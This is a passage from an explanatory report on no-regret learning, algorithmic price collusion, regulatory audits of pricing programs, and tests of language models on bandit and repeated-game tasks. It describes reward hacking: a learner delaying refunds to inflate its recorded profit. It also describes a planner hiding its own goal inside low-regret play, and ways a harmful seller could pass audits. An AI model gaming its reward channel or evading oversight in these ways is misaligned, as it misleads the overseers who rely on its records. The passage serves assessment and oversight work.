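Limited exploration can have a similar result even when the programs are not identical. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes experiments with Q-learning programs that had no memory of past prices. Programs that learned what every price would have earned came to price competitively, while those that learned only from their own price kept prices too high. The second group treated each price's past profits as independent samples from an unchanging market, but those profits depended on what the rival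 was trying at the time. Calvano and colleagues got nearly competitive prices without memory, so whether a program without memory prices competitively also depends on its exploration and feedback.

Many economists would not call such mistakes collusion. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts, and they expect companies to get rid of programs that optimize badly. That expectation seems weak when both programs make the same mistake. In the headphones example, each owner sees $2,400 an hour instead of $2,000 and has no obvious reason to investigate. The customer pays $98 either way, but the distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, since more exploration might fix the mistake but would not necessarily stop the programs from punishing price cuts.

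Automated pricing was common in real markets long before the current generation of AI. Calvano and colleagues cite a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. But evidence from these markets is harder to interpret than the experiments, because companies seldom reveal how their software works and high prices can have ordinary causes, such as rising costs or strong demand. Although the simulations show what learners can do, we can't use them to work out how much of any real price is due to learners.

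Courts have interpreted the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, to require an express agreement between sellers, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues explain. Two programs that reach high prices independently have made no such agreement. An investigator who read the source code in Calvano's experiment would find instructions to read both firms' last prices and maximize profit, but no sign of intent to collude. It is also unclear what a regulator should forbid. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that a seller who deliberately commits to a high price behaves just like an ignorant one who picked that price without thinking. The paper proposes checking each seller's regret from market data.

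### What determined the size of the harm

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, when the price rises from 1.47 to 1.78, customers pay 21% more per unit and buy about 12% fewer units. The pricing programs had no model of their rival and no explicit plan. They could not have resisted being switched off, because none of their actions could affect whether they kept running. The no-regret learners in the other study did not take later rounds into account either. Language models can also fix prices in experiments, but much simpler programs are enough to do so.

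A check for plans or self-preservation would miss the harm from overcharging, so an assessor has to look at what the actions reach. An overcharge of a few dollars is a nuisance on headphones but serious on heating fuel, and the harm grows with the number of customers who cannot buy elsewhere.

The other sellers matter just as much. In the table above, the same learner is harmless or expensive depending on its competitor, so testing the program alone isn't enough. The shop should test it against a copy of itself, a seller that picks prices with fixed odds, and a simulation of the actual rival based on whatever is known about it. The shop should also ask the vendor who else uses the software.

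But a narrow action scope did limit the damage. The only harm these programs could do, however long they ran, was to overcharge customers for one product. The headphone program cannot charge more than $98, the highest price on its list. If the competitive price is $70, the worst possible overcharge is $28 a pair, and the owner can halve it by removing every price above $84. This limit holds even if nobody understands what the program has learned.

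### Questions about the list of actions

The list of prices sets a firm limit only if nothing can add to it, so the assessor should first find out whether the list can grow. Suppose a script adds a price $2 above the current maximum whenever the highest price has been the most profitable for a week. Exp3 still chooses from a short list at any one time, but after a year of such weeks the top price could be $202. The script might look like routine maintenance, but it removes the only firm limit on what customers pay. Software updates and new permissions can have the same effect.

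An assessor should also check whether any action can change the list of options or the reward channel, the route by which results reach the program as rewards. A price affects recorded profit through sales, as the owner intended. But if the program can also choose when the shop processes refunds, it can raise this hour's recorded profit by delaying them. Exp3 can learn to do this without any concept of cheating, because it tries the delay at random, records a higher reward and then chooses the delay more often, just as it would with a good price. To look for such routes, an assessor can list everything the program has permission to write to, then trace which items affect its reward or its list of options.

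The last check is whether an action can affect people outside the game. The regret formula includes only the shop's profit, so a customer's $28 overpayment enters it only as $28 of extra reward. Low regret therefore doesn't show whether customers are better or worse off. If their losses matter to the owner or a regulator, someone has to measure them separately, penalize them in the reward, or remove the harmful prices from the list.

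## Check what can be proved and audited

An overseer can calculate the least that a simple learner like Hedge should earn on average, without knowing anything about the opponent. Suppose Hedge has three actions, and one of them would earn at least 0.2 points in every round, though nobody knows which. Over a million rounds, that action would earn at least 200,000 points. Hedge's expected regret is at most √(2T ln n), or about 1,480 points, so Hedge should earn at least 198,500 points on average.

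### When every player has low regret

If every player in a repeated game has vanishing regret, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the definition, a hypothetical mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a known list and privately tells each player which action to take. The list is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives a short proof that uses the record of past rounds as the mediator's list. Committing to a fixed action against that list earns, on average, what the action would have earned in those rounds, so a player without regret has nothing to gain from it.

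Such an equilibrium can still include obvious mistakes. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 6 points each for a tie. In every round one shows scissors and the other shows paper, and they swap roles after each round. Both average zero, and no fixed move would earn more, so neither has any external regret. But each plays paper only against scissors, so playing rock instead would have won those rounds.

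Sellers with no external regret can still charge very high prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study two shops whose customers always buy from one or the other. The product costs nothing to make, and the competitive price is $2. Suppose both shops charge $10 in 99% of rounds and $1,000 in the rest, always matching each other. Each earns an average of $9.95 per round, about half of it from the expensive rounds. A constant price a little below $1,000 would win nearly all the customers in those rounds but almost none in the others, and would earn about $9.92. A constant price a little below $10 would lose the high profits from the expensive rounds and earn about $7. Neither shop therefore has external regret, although both earn almost ten times the competitive profit.

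Some no-regret algorithms would reach this outcome, but the common ones would not. Nisan and Zerah define a class of learners that almost never choose an action if a single alternative has beaten it in nearly every round so far. They prove that two such learners end up within two price steps of the competitive price almost all the time. Standard versions of Hedge and Exp3 belong to this class, and so does every learner with low swap regret. Q-learning does not, because it can accept a lower profit now for a higher one later. An overseer can therefore prove more by knowing which algorithm a shop uses than by knowing only that its regret is low.

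### Averages can settle while play keeps moving

In matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose two copies of Hedge play with η = 0.01, and each is scored against the other's probabilities to remove the luck of individual draws. If the matching player starts with a 40-point lead for heads, it plays heads 60% of the time. The other player shifts towards tails, the matching player follows, and after about 630 rounds both have nearly returned to their starting probabilities. Over each cycle, both play heads about half the time and have almost no regret, but their probabilities never converge.

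*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that a large family of learners, including Hedge, behaves this way in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. From almost any starting point, the players return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where they began. The theorem assumes that learning happens continuously in time. When the players learn in separate rounds, the swings in the example grow by about 3% per lap.

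Faster learning can make behaviour less stable. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) describes a population that uses multiplicative weights to choose between two options, such as two roads. The outcome depends on a number a, which grows with the learning rate and the amount of traffic. If the roads are identical and a is at most 8, the traffic settles at an even split. At a = 10, each road's share of drivers alternates daily between about 86% and 14% forever. With unequal roads and a larger a, daily traffic can become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start eventually make it unpredictable. Even then, each road's long-run average share is the one that would balance the traffic.

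Someone who checked only those averages would see nothing wrong, although one road is jammed every day. But regret reveals the problem at a = 10, because a driver shares the road with 75% of the traffic on an average day and would share it with only 50% by never switching. These drivers use Hedge's rule with a learning rate too high for its guarantee to be useful. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) shows how to calculate long-run regret and costs even when play is chaotic, so an overseer may know the average harm without being able to predict the harm on a given day.

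### What a system with low regret can still do

A regret bound limits total regret across all rounds, so it cannot rule out any single act. With rewards between −1 and 1, a learner can fall at most two points behind the best action in one round. A system could therefore play the best action for more than 999,000 rounds, play the worst one for 740 rounds in a row, and stay within the limit of 1,480.

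Including disasters in the reward does not solve this because, as Roth explains, the bound grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards. If the learner can gain or lose a million dollars in a single round, the bound for a million rounds is about $1.5 billion, even if most rounds involve only a dollar.

A far-sighted planner can also have low regret. If a system copies Hedge in all but 1,000 of a million rounds and uses those 1,000 to pursue its own plan, this adds at most 0.002 points per round to its average regret. An overseer who looked only at regret would have no reason to suspect the system.

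Some planners have vanishing external regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller deliberately steers a common type of learner, such as Exp3, towards high prices. Prices stay above the competitive level for a fixed share of the rounds, however long the game lasts, and both sellers earn more than they could if both had low swap regret. Both sellers' external regret vanishes, so it can't be used to tell the manipulator from the program it manipulates.

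### Auditing prices from records

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose that regulators audit the records of pricing programs. They argue that a neural network's source code reveals little about its behaviour and simulated tests can cover only a small fraction of the situations it will encounter. A company can also make its software behave differently under test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

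The audit uses swap regret, and one example shows why external regret is not strict enough. Two sellers have costs of $10 and $20, and each customer values each product at some random amount up to $100. The competitive prices are about $50 and $55, but both sellers charge $66, except that the first seller can recognize customers who value neither product above $50 and offers them a price of $30. The first seller earns an average of $17.80 per customer, while the best single price would have earned $17.73, so it has no external regret. It does have swap regret, because it would have earned $19.11 if it had charged $60 wherever it charged $66.

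The seller has to record its price in each round, the share of demand it won, and the probability with which it chose each price. The audit then works like this:

1. Estimate what every price would have sold, using the same importance weighting as Exp3.
2. For each price the seller charged, find the replacement that would have added the most profit, and add up these gains to get the swap regret.
3. Repeat the calculation for every production cost the regulator finds plausible, and keep the lowest result.
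4. Add a margin for sampling error, and pass the seller if the total is at most twice the regulator's threshold.

The original audit required the seller to give every price some chance of being charged in every round. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For any price the seller could not have charged, it pessimistically assumes that the seller would have sold as much as at the nearest lower price it might have charged, or would have sold to everyone if there is no such price.

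This makes the audit very hard to pass for a program that doesn't randomize. Suppose a program always charges $78 for headphones that cost $50, and half of the customers buy, so it earns $14 per customer. The audit assumes that everyone would have bought at $76, for a profit of $26. The program therefore appears to have regret of at least $12 per customer, even if $78 really is its best price.

The audit also needs a great deal of data. Hartline and colleagues prove that this number of rounds is enough:

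T ≥ 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kp/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices, p is the highest price, π is the lowest probability of any price the seller uses, r is the regret threshold per round, and α is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. The headphone program has twenty prices up to $98 and gives each at least a 0.5% chance. Suppose one customer arrives each hour, the threshold is $1, and the regulator accepts a 5% chance of error. The formula then requires about three trillion rounds, or 340 million years. Because of the error margin in step 4, the program would fail the audit for the first 86 million years, however competitive its prices were.

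A market with a million rounds per second would produce enough data in five weeks. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits online markets with very frequent transactions, and they leave reducing the data requirement as an open problem. The audit defines competitive behaviour clearly, but nobody can currently check in practice whether an hourly pricing program meets that definition.

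### How a harmful system could pass

Even with enough data, a seller can pass the audit while overcharging if its prices would be competitive for a seller with higher costs. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two Q-learning programs usually settled on prices equivalent to $60 and $65, although the competitive prices were $50 and $55. The audit estimated the first program's regret at about $1.20 per round using its true cost of $10, but only about $0.30 using an assumed cost of $30. With a regret limit of $0.60, the program would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered $30 plausible. This could happen without anyone entering a false cost, since the program had the correct one throughout. A regulator can reduce this problem by investigating costs, or by requiring pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter.

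A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. The audit covers only what happened in one run, so passing doesn't guarantee good behaviour next year. For example, a program that flips a coin to decide whether to collude passes if it happens not to. Because the records contain only prices and sales, the audit would also miss a program that raised its recorded profit by delaying refunds.

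The regulator has to audit every seller in the market. The learner that faced a seller choosing prices at random with fixed odds would pass, because it responded well to its market, but that seller would fail. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that this outcome is non-competitive but is not collusion under any reasonable definition. A failed audit therefore doesn't prove a conspiracy, and a seller that is merely bad at setting prices would also fail.

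The audit paper also expresses concern about learners that minimize policy regret, because they may sustain high prices. An owner might prefer such a learner for that reason, so the owner and the regulator may want different guarantees.

### Estimating a goal from low regret

If we assume that a learner has low regret, we can work backwards from its behaviour to what it values. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, do this for advertisers who bid for space next to search results. An advertiser pays for each click, but outsiders do not know how much a click is worth to it. Here is a simplified example for one week:

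| Bids | Clicks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser's actual bids | 100 | $120 |
| A constant higher bid | 150 | $220 |
| A constant lower bid | 60 | $30 |

If the advertiser has no regret about the higher bid, another 50 clicks were not worth another $100, so a click is worth at most $2. If it has no regret about the lower bid, the 40 extra clicks it got by bidding more were worth the extra $90, so a click is worth at least $2.25. No value meets both conditions, so the advertiser must have some regret. The smallest regret that fits the data is $5.56, at a value of $2.11 per click. If we allow a regret of up to $10, any value from $2.00 to $2.20 fits.

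The result is an estimate of the advertiser's goal and a measure of how badly the advertiser must have pursued it. More data makes the estimate more precise, but slowly. Under the weakest smoothness conditions that Nekipelov and colleagues consider, cutting the error by 90% takes more than a thousand times as many auctions.

A test of the method used one week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often. For about 30% of the ads in an account, the bids had almost no regret under some assumed value per click. For the other ads, regret was spread fairly evenly up to 40% of what the best constant bid would have earned, which suggests that the bidding software was still learning. Advertisers typically bid around 60% of the estimated value of a click.

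Nobody knew the true values in that data, so the estimates could not be checked directly. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied the method to 120 bidders in an experiment and found a single best-fitting value for all but one of them, though those values could still be wrong.

Prediction is a better test. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) compared regret-based predictions with standard forecasts from past bids, again using Bing data. The two did about equally well under stable conditions, but the regret-based predictions were better when conditions changed. By Rohin Shah's test, this is some evidence that the estimated goals captured something real.

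The method can only estimate a goal of the kind the analyst assumes. If an advertiser bids high to exhaust a competitor's budget, the analyst will interpret this as a high value per click or as poor learning. If an owner enters a false payoff, as Ann did to influence Bob's program, the method will recover that false payoff.

### Hedge, a neural network and a language model

These methods need only records, but an overseer usually wants to predict what a system will do next. How well the overseer can predict this depends on the kind of learner.

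| | Hedge with three totals | Deep network updated online | Language model prompted with its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes between rounds | Three numbers | Often millions of weights | The text in the prompt |
| The learning rule | Known and easy to analyse | Known, but its effects are hard to predict | Nobody wrote one |
| Regret guarantee | Against every opponent | None in general | None in general |
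| What tests can cover | Every state in a short game | A sample of states | A sample of histories |

After 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, Hedge's totals depend only on how often the opponent played each move. There are 20,301 possible sets of counts, and a computer can check Hedge's next move for all of them in well under a second. If none of those sets of counts produces a bad surprise, there can't be one in round 201.

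The overseer of a deep network has neither this complete check nor the proof. Standard regret guarantees for gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, require the loss to be a convex function of the weights, which means roughly that it has a single valley. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the guarantees do not apply. The overseer still knows the update rule and the reward, and can copy the weights, replay an episode or freeze the network.

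An external wrapper can also restore part of the guarantee. Hartline and colleagues describe a proposal to attach a "pricing wrapper" to any pricing program so that the combination has low regret. For example, Hedge could choose each hour between the network's suggestion and a few fixed prices. The combination would then do nearly as well as the best of those options, even if nobody understood the network. But this guarantee covers only total reward, and the network could still suggest a harmful price in any given hour.

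With a language model, the overseer also loses the learning rule. A 200-round history of the opponent's moves can take about 10⁹⁵ forms, and the model could respond differently to each one, while Hedge treats all histories with the same counts alike. The model might respond to a pattern, such as the opponent always playing rock after losing, or to a single unusual sentence in the prompt. This makes it hard to inspect, even though its weights, unlike those of a network that keeps changing, stay the same and the history is in plain text.

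Language also makes the list of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible replies of twenty words. Hedge's regret bound would be only about 13 times as large as it is for three actions, but Hedge would have to store a total for every reply. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) avoids this by assuming that the learner can use a procedure that finds the best reply to the opponent's past play, with some random noise added. The paper also obtains low swap regret if a small, unknown set of replies always beats the rest, as sensible sentences might beat gibberish. Nobody has shown that a language model contains such a procedure, so these theorems give no guarantee about the model itself. They describe a learner that someone could try to build around a model.

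## Language models in bandit problems

Suppose the headphone shop replaces Exp3 with a language model. Every hour, a script sends the model the task, the list of twenty prices and a log of every price charged so far with the profit it earned. The model replies with the next price. Its weights never change, but the log grows by a line an hour, so the model can give a different answer at noon than at eleven. Researchers call it in-context learning when a language model changes its behaviour because of what is in its input.

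The state of this learner is text. An engineer can check this the same way as with Hedge, by giving the same prompt to a second copy of the model, which will choose with the same probabilities. If the shop opens a new conversation without the log, the model starts over. But if the model saves notes to a file and the script adds the file to the next prompt, closing the conversation resets very little. Rohin Shah had this kind of system in mind when he doubted that a product stays fixed just because its parameters do. The assessor should count the file as part of the state and find out who else can write to it.

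Hedge always uses its totals in the same way. A language model could average the log, look for a pattern in it, copy its last line or ignore it, and nobody can tell from the model's weights which it will do. Researchers therefore give models very simple problems and observe how they behave.

### Five buttons, one slightly better

The usual test comes from *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024). In each round, a model presses one of five buttons. One button gives a point 60% of the time, and the other four each give a point 40% of the time. The model does not know which button is best and, like Exp3, sees only the result of its own choice. Over 100 rounds, always pressing the best button would earn 60 points on average, and never pressing it would earn 40.

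Regret in this setting usually means expected regret, so each press of a worse button adds 0.2. Pressing at random for 100 rounds costs 16 points. Total reward is a poor guide to who is learning, because luck alone moves it by about five points either way, and longer tests are expensive when every round is a query to a model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also counted two kinds of failure:

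- In a suffix failure, the player never presses the best button in the second half of the game.
- In a uniform-like failure, the player keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often and never uses what it has learned.

Suffix failures are typical of the greedy algorithm, which tries each button once and from then on presses the one with the highest average reward. If the best button gives no reward on its first try and another button gives one, the algorithm never returns to the best button, because the other button's average stays above zero. The first five presses alone cause this in about 35% of games.

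A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. It adds a bonus to each button's average, with larger bonuses for buttons it has pressed less often, so a button with an unlucky start gets another chance.

### One prompt that worked

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 32 prompt designs. Some prompts described the options as buttons and others as advertisements, and some hinted at the need to explore. The history appeared either as a raw log or as a count and an average for each option. The models had to give either a single choice or a probability for each option, and they either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought).

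The table shows some of the results for 100 rounds. A player that never presses the best button earns an average reward of 0, and one that always presses it earns 1. Each GPT-4 row covers ten runs.

| Player | Suffix failures | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.55 |
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, gives a probability for each button | 0% | 0.33 |
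| GPT-4 with hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 0.68 |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 0.47 |

Only the last prompt avoided both kinds of failure. With the prompt that asked for probabilities, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures because it spread its presses too evenly. GPT-4 did worse with the basic prompt in a longer test of 20 runs, each with 500 rounds, where over 60% of the runs ended in suffix failure.

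The best prompt differs between the two columns of the table. Someone who compared median rewards after 100 rounds would have chosen a prompt with a 30% failure rate. This is because a model that settles on one button early sometimes picks the right one, and in those runs it earns more than a careful player who keeps checking the others.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute much of the success to the summary. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, the successful prompt had suffix failures in 3% of runs, compared with 12% for the same prompt with a raw log. The difference is about four runs, which is weak evidence by itself. The summary also changes what the learner is, because a script stores everything UCB needs, five counts and five averages, and the model only chooses an arm.

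Even the successful setup falls short of a no-regret learner. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran it at temperature zero, so the model always gave its most likely answer and an opponent could predict it. UCB is just as predictable. Both can do well when the buttons have fixed odds, but that is a much weaker achievement than doing well against every opponent.

### Knowing the right move and not making it

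Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes of such failures in small and medium-sized models, mainly three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The simplest cause was greediness. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the versions with 9 and 27 billion weights tried about 65% of the buttons and then stopped trying new ones, while the 2-billion version tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter.

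Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which the last action appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest did so only 14% of the time, but it was greedy instead, favoring the action with the best rewards so far. An outsider who could add lines to a small model's memory file might therefore steer it toward an action just by repeating that action in the file.

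The third problem was a failure to act on correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's score and act on the result. It identified the right button in nearly nine rounds out of ten, but it both identified and pressed that button in only about 22% of all rounds. In 58%, it calculated correctly and then pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

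The gap varies a lot between models. When *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the exercise with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the model identified the right button only 13.7% of the time and chose it in 42% of those cases, so its main problem was identifying the button. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measured a similar gap in tool use. It took the percentage of cases where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the percentage where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 43 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2 points for the version trained to reason.

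A model's statements about exploration can also mislead an assessor. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but the strength of their stated intention to explore did not correlate with how new or rare their choices were. The correlation became positive once the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

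Training reduced all of these problems but did not eliminate them. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning, strengthening whatever reasoning led to higher rewards. The smallest model's coverage of the buttons rose by 12 percentage points, and after short runs of repetition it copied the most frequent action 35% of the time instead of 70%. Regret fell too, but the models still explored less well than UCB. Simply making the model try every button once at the start also improved results greatly, so the models could often choose well when given information they did not gather on their own.

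### What reasoning improves

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave models two games that psychologists had already given to people. One had two options with fixed average rewards and lasted ten rounds. The other had four options whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds. Zhang and colleagues described every player with the same formula, in which the chance of choosing option k is proportional to:

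exp(β × [Q(k) + φS(k) + ρL(k)])

Q(k) is the estimated reward, S(k) is the uncertainty about it, and L(k) is 1 if the player chose k in the last round and 0 otherwise. With φ and ρ at zero, this is Hedge's exponential rule applied to estimated rewards. A low β means random exploration, a high φ means the player deliberately tries options it is unsure about, and a high ρ means it tends to repeat its last choice.

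In the simpler game, letting models reason before answering generally raised φ and made their choices less random, in some cases to human levels or beyond. In the drifting game, people had the lowest regret. Reasoning brought the regret of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 close to the human level and below that of the standard algorithms. But the reasoning models whose φ could be compared still did little deliberate exploring, so similar regret does not show that a model and a person explore in the same way.

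A bandit problem requires both collecting evidence and drawing conclusions from it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these two skills in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their task, one of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without any reward and then named the biased one. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games, while people and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, succeeded in about 61%.

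Guiomar and colleagues then asked how well each player would have done if it had reasoned perfectly about the evidence it had collected. In the eight models tested with and without extended reasoning, extended reasoning cut the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but the losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions as well as people did, but every model chose its presses less well than people did. This fits what Schmied and colleagues saw, although Guiomar and colleagues tested newer models on a different task.

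Randomness is another possible remedy. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the temperature made no systematic difference, but Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, found a large one in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They also built a wrapper that asks the model for a list of possible actions, scores each by how probable the model finds its wording, and picks among them almost at random at first and more selectively later. These are averages over 20 runs of 500 rounds for the language model and 1,000 for UCB:

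| Player | Regret | Best-arm choices | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 10% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 68% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the wrapper | 28.7 | 70% | 0% |
| UCB | 17.6 | 82% | 1% |

The first three rows use identical weights, but an assessor who tests the bare model and an owner who runs it inside a wrapper are dealing with different learners.

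### The newest models tested

Results for larger models are mixed. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model send each arithmetic question to one of two assistants, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, each model tended to settle on one assistant within the first few rounds, often the worse one. Even after 25 questions each, the worse assistant would be ahead about one time in five, so choosing it is an understandable mistake. Deciding after only a few questions is harder to justify, though always using the worse assistant would give only five fewer correct answers in 50, on average.

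*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), published in October, tests the most recent models in a simulated laboratory campaign. Each model can make 60 noisy measurements to search 160,000 candidates, and then it names one. Only the true quality of that final pick counts, so the task tests exploration without measuring regret. The model's only memory is the history in its prompt. Karim and Keon compared each model with simple scripted strategies, which spent between 24% and 38% of their measurements on candidates they had already measured.

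| Model | Share of repeat measurements |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |

All five models made a worse final pick than a script that mostly guessed at small changes to its best candidate, but they failed for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the script but often based its pick on a single lucky reading. The three models at the top of the table ran out of new candidates to suggest, and giving them a list of untried ones reduced their repeats. A running summary of their results, which seemed to help GPT-4 in 2024, changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. On one of two sets of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol's average pick was better than the script's, but the lead was uncertain.

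Karim and Keon tested these models without tools or supporting software, so the figures may not hold for the same models inside a fuller system. There are no comparable results for the strongest models of late 2026, which may not share these weaknesses.

### Poor learning and competent goals

A model that settles on a button after three presses is a poor regret minimizer, but it may be very good at pursuing a goal elsewhere. If someone asks it to find the cheapest train to Leeds, it can compare the listed fares instead of learning by trial which train is cheap. Most of a language model's usefulness comes from knowledge it had before the conversation began. Training can even make a model better at tasks but less willing to explore. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), reinforcement learning on tasks reduced the share of an environment's key places and objects that a small Qwen model discovered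 on its own, from 28.5% to 18.8%.

Hedge is the opposite case. It has low regret against every opponent, but it never plans, and it kept playing a worthless move in the devaluation test. A bandit score therefore can't replace a test of goal-directedness. The score still matters to the shop because it measures how well the model learns from rewards in its prompt.

A bad score also doesn't limit what the whole system can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround for models that know what to do but fail to do it: the model writes the algorithm as a program, and ordinary software runs it. UCB and Exp3 each take a few lines of code. A model that fails with five buttons in conversation could become a good learner, even one with a regret guarantee, once it is allowed to run code. The assessor should therefore test the model with the tools it will have in use.

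### Change the prompt and test again

Renaming the actions does not change how Hedge chooses among them, but it does change how language models choose. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) showed this by giving models three fields to farm, with average harvests of 75, 50 and 25. In the results below, harvests did not vary randomly, so trying each field once revealed exactly what it would yield. The figures are regret as a share of the maximum possible, so 0 means always choosing the best field and 1 means always choosing the worst.

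| Names of the fields | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Best field is "Productive Grassland", worst is "Arid Desert" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The same two names swapped | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

OLMo's regret is almost perfect in the second row and almost as bad as possible in the third. In both cases it mostly chose the field that sounded fertile and did not find out about the others. Its low regret in the second row came from a good guess, which an assessor who tested only sensible names would have mistaken for learning. Gemini ignored the names here, but when the task was to recommend clothes, misleading names raised its regret from 0.15 to 0.56.

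The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative. Austin and colleagues tested this by subtracting 100 from every reward, so that the best field gave −25 and the worst −75. The change would not affect Hedge's probabilities, which depend only on the differences between totals. A shop that sets prices with a language model could therefore change the model's behavior by logging each hour's shortfall from a target, as a negative number, instead of its profit.

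An assessor should run the model with the exact prompt that the owner will use, since that is the learner customers will meet. The assessor should then vary the prompt to find out what the result depends on:

- Replace meaningful names with random codes, then attach the attractive names to the worst options.
- Add or subtract a constant from every reward.
- Give the history as a raw log and as a summary, and shuffle the lines of the log. UCB would choose the same button in any order.
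- Switch reasoning on and off, and change the temperature.
- Start the model from histories that different players produced.

A single choice means little without the history behind it, because the same algorithm could look adventurous or cautious depending on that history. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave UCB histories of random play, it picked the least-tried button 46% of the time, but on histories from its own play it did so only 9% of the time.

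Each variation also needs enough runs. If a model has no suffix failures in ten runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Forty runs without a failure lower that limit to about 7%. The assessor should report failures alongside average regret, because *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training can lower a model's average regret while making it more likely to give up on the best option early.

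## Language models in repeated games, and training them for low regret

Unlike the buttons in a bandit problem, an opponent can react to a player and exploit predictable play. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, therefore tested language models on losses that change over time and in games against each other. The models had full information, so they did not need to explore. Before each round, the prompt listed each action's loss in every earlier round, and the model replied with a probability for each action. The researchers asked the model to use this history but did not explain how or mention regret.

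### Testing for no regret in a finite game

A no-regret guarantee describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, but experiments are finite, so Park and colleagues used two tests. The first counts how often the average regret per round falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, 18 or more falls in the 24 steps of a 25-round game would happen only about 1% of the time. The second fits a straight line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of the number of rounds. A slope below 1 suggests that regret is growing more slowly than the number of rounds. Hedge's bound has a slope of 0.5.

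Neither test can establish a guarantee. Suppose a learner's regret after t rounds is 10 + 0.1t. Its average regret falls in every round and its slope is below 1, so it passes both tests, but it never stops losing 0.1 points a round to the best fixed action.

GPT-4 passed the test on most of the sequences, including random losses, losses with a steady trend and losses that moved in waves. Its regret was sometimes lower than that of two standard algorithms, follow the perturbed leader and follow the regularized leader (a family that includes Hedge). GPT-3.5 and the open models did worse. In games of 500 rounds, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the total loss of each action. On one set of random losses, its slope was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for follow the regularized leader. At those rates, doubling the length of the game would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about 1.8 and the algorithm's by about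 1.5.

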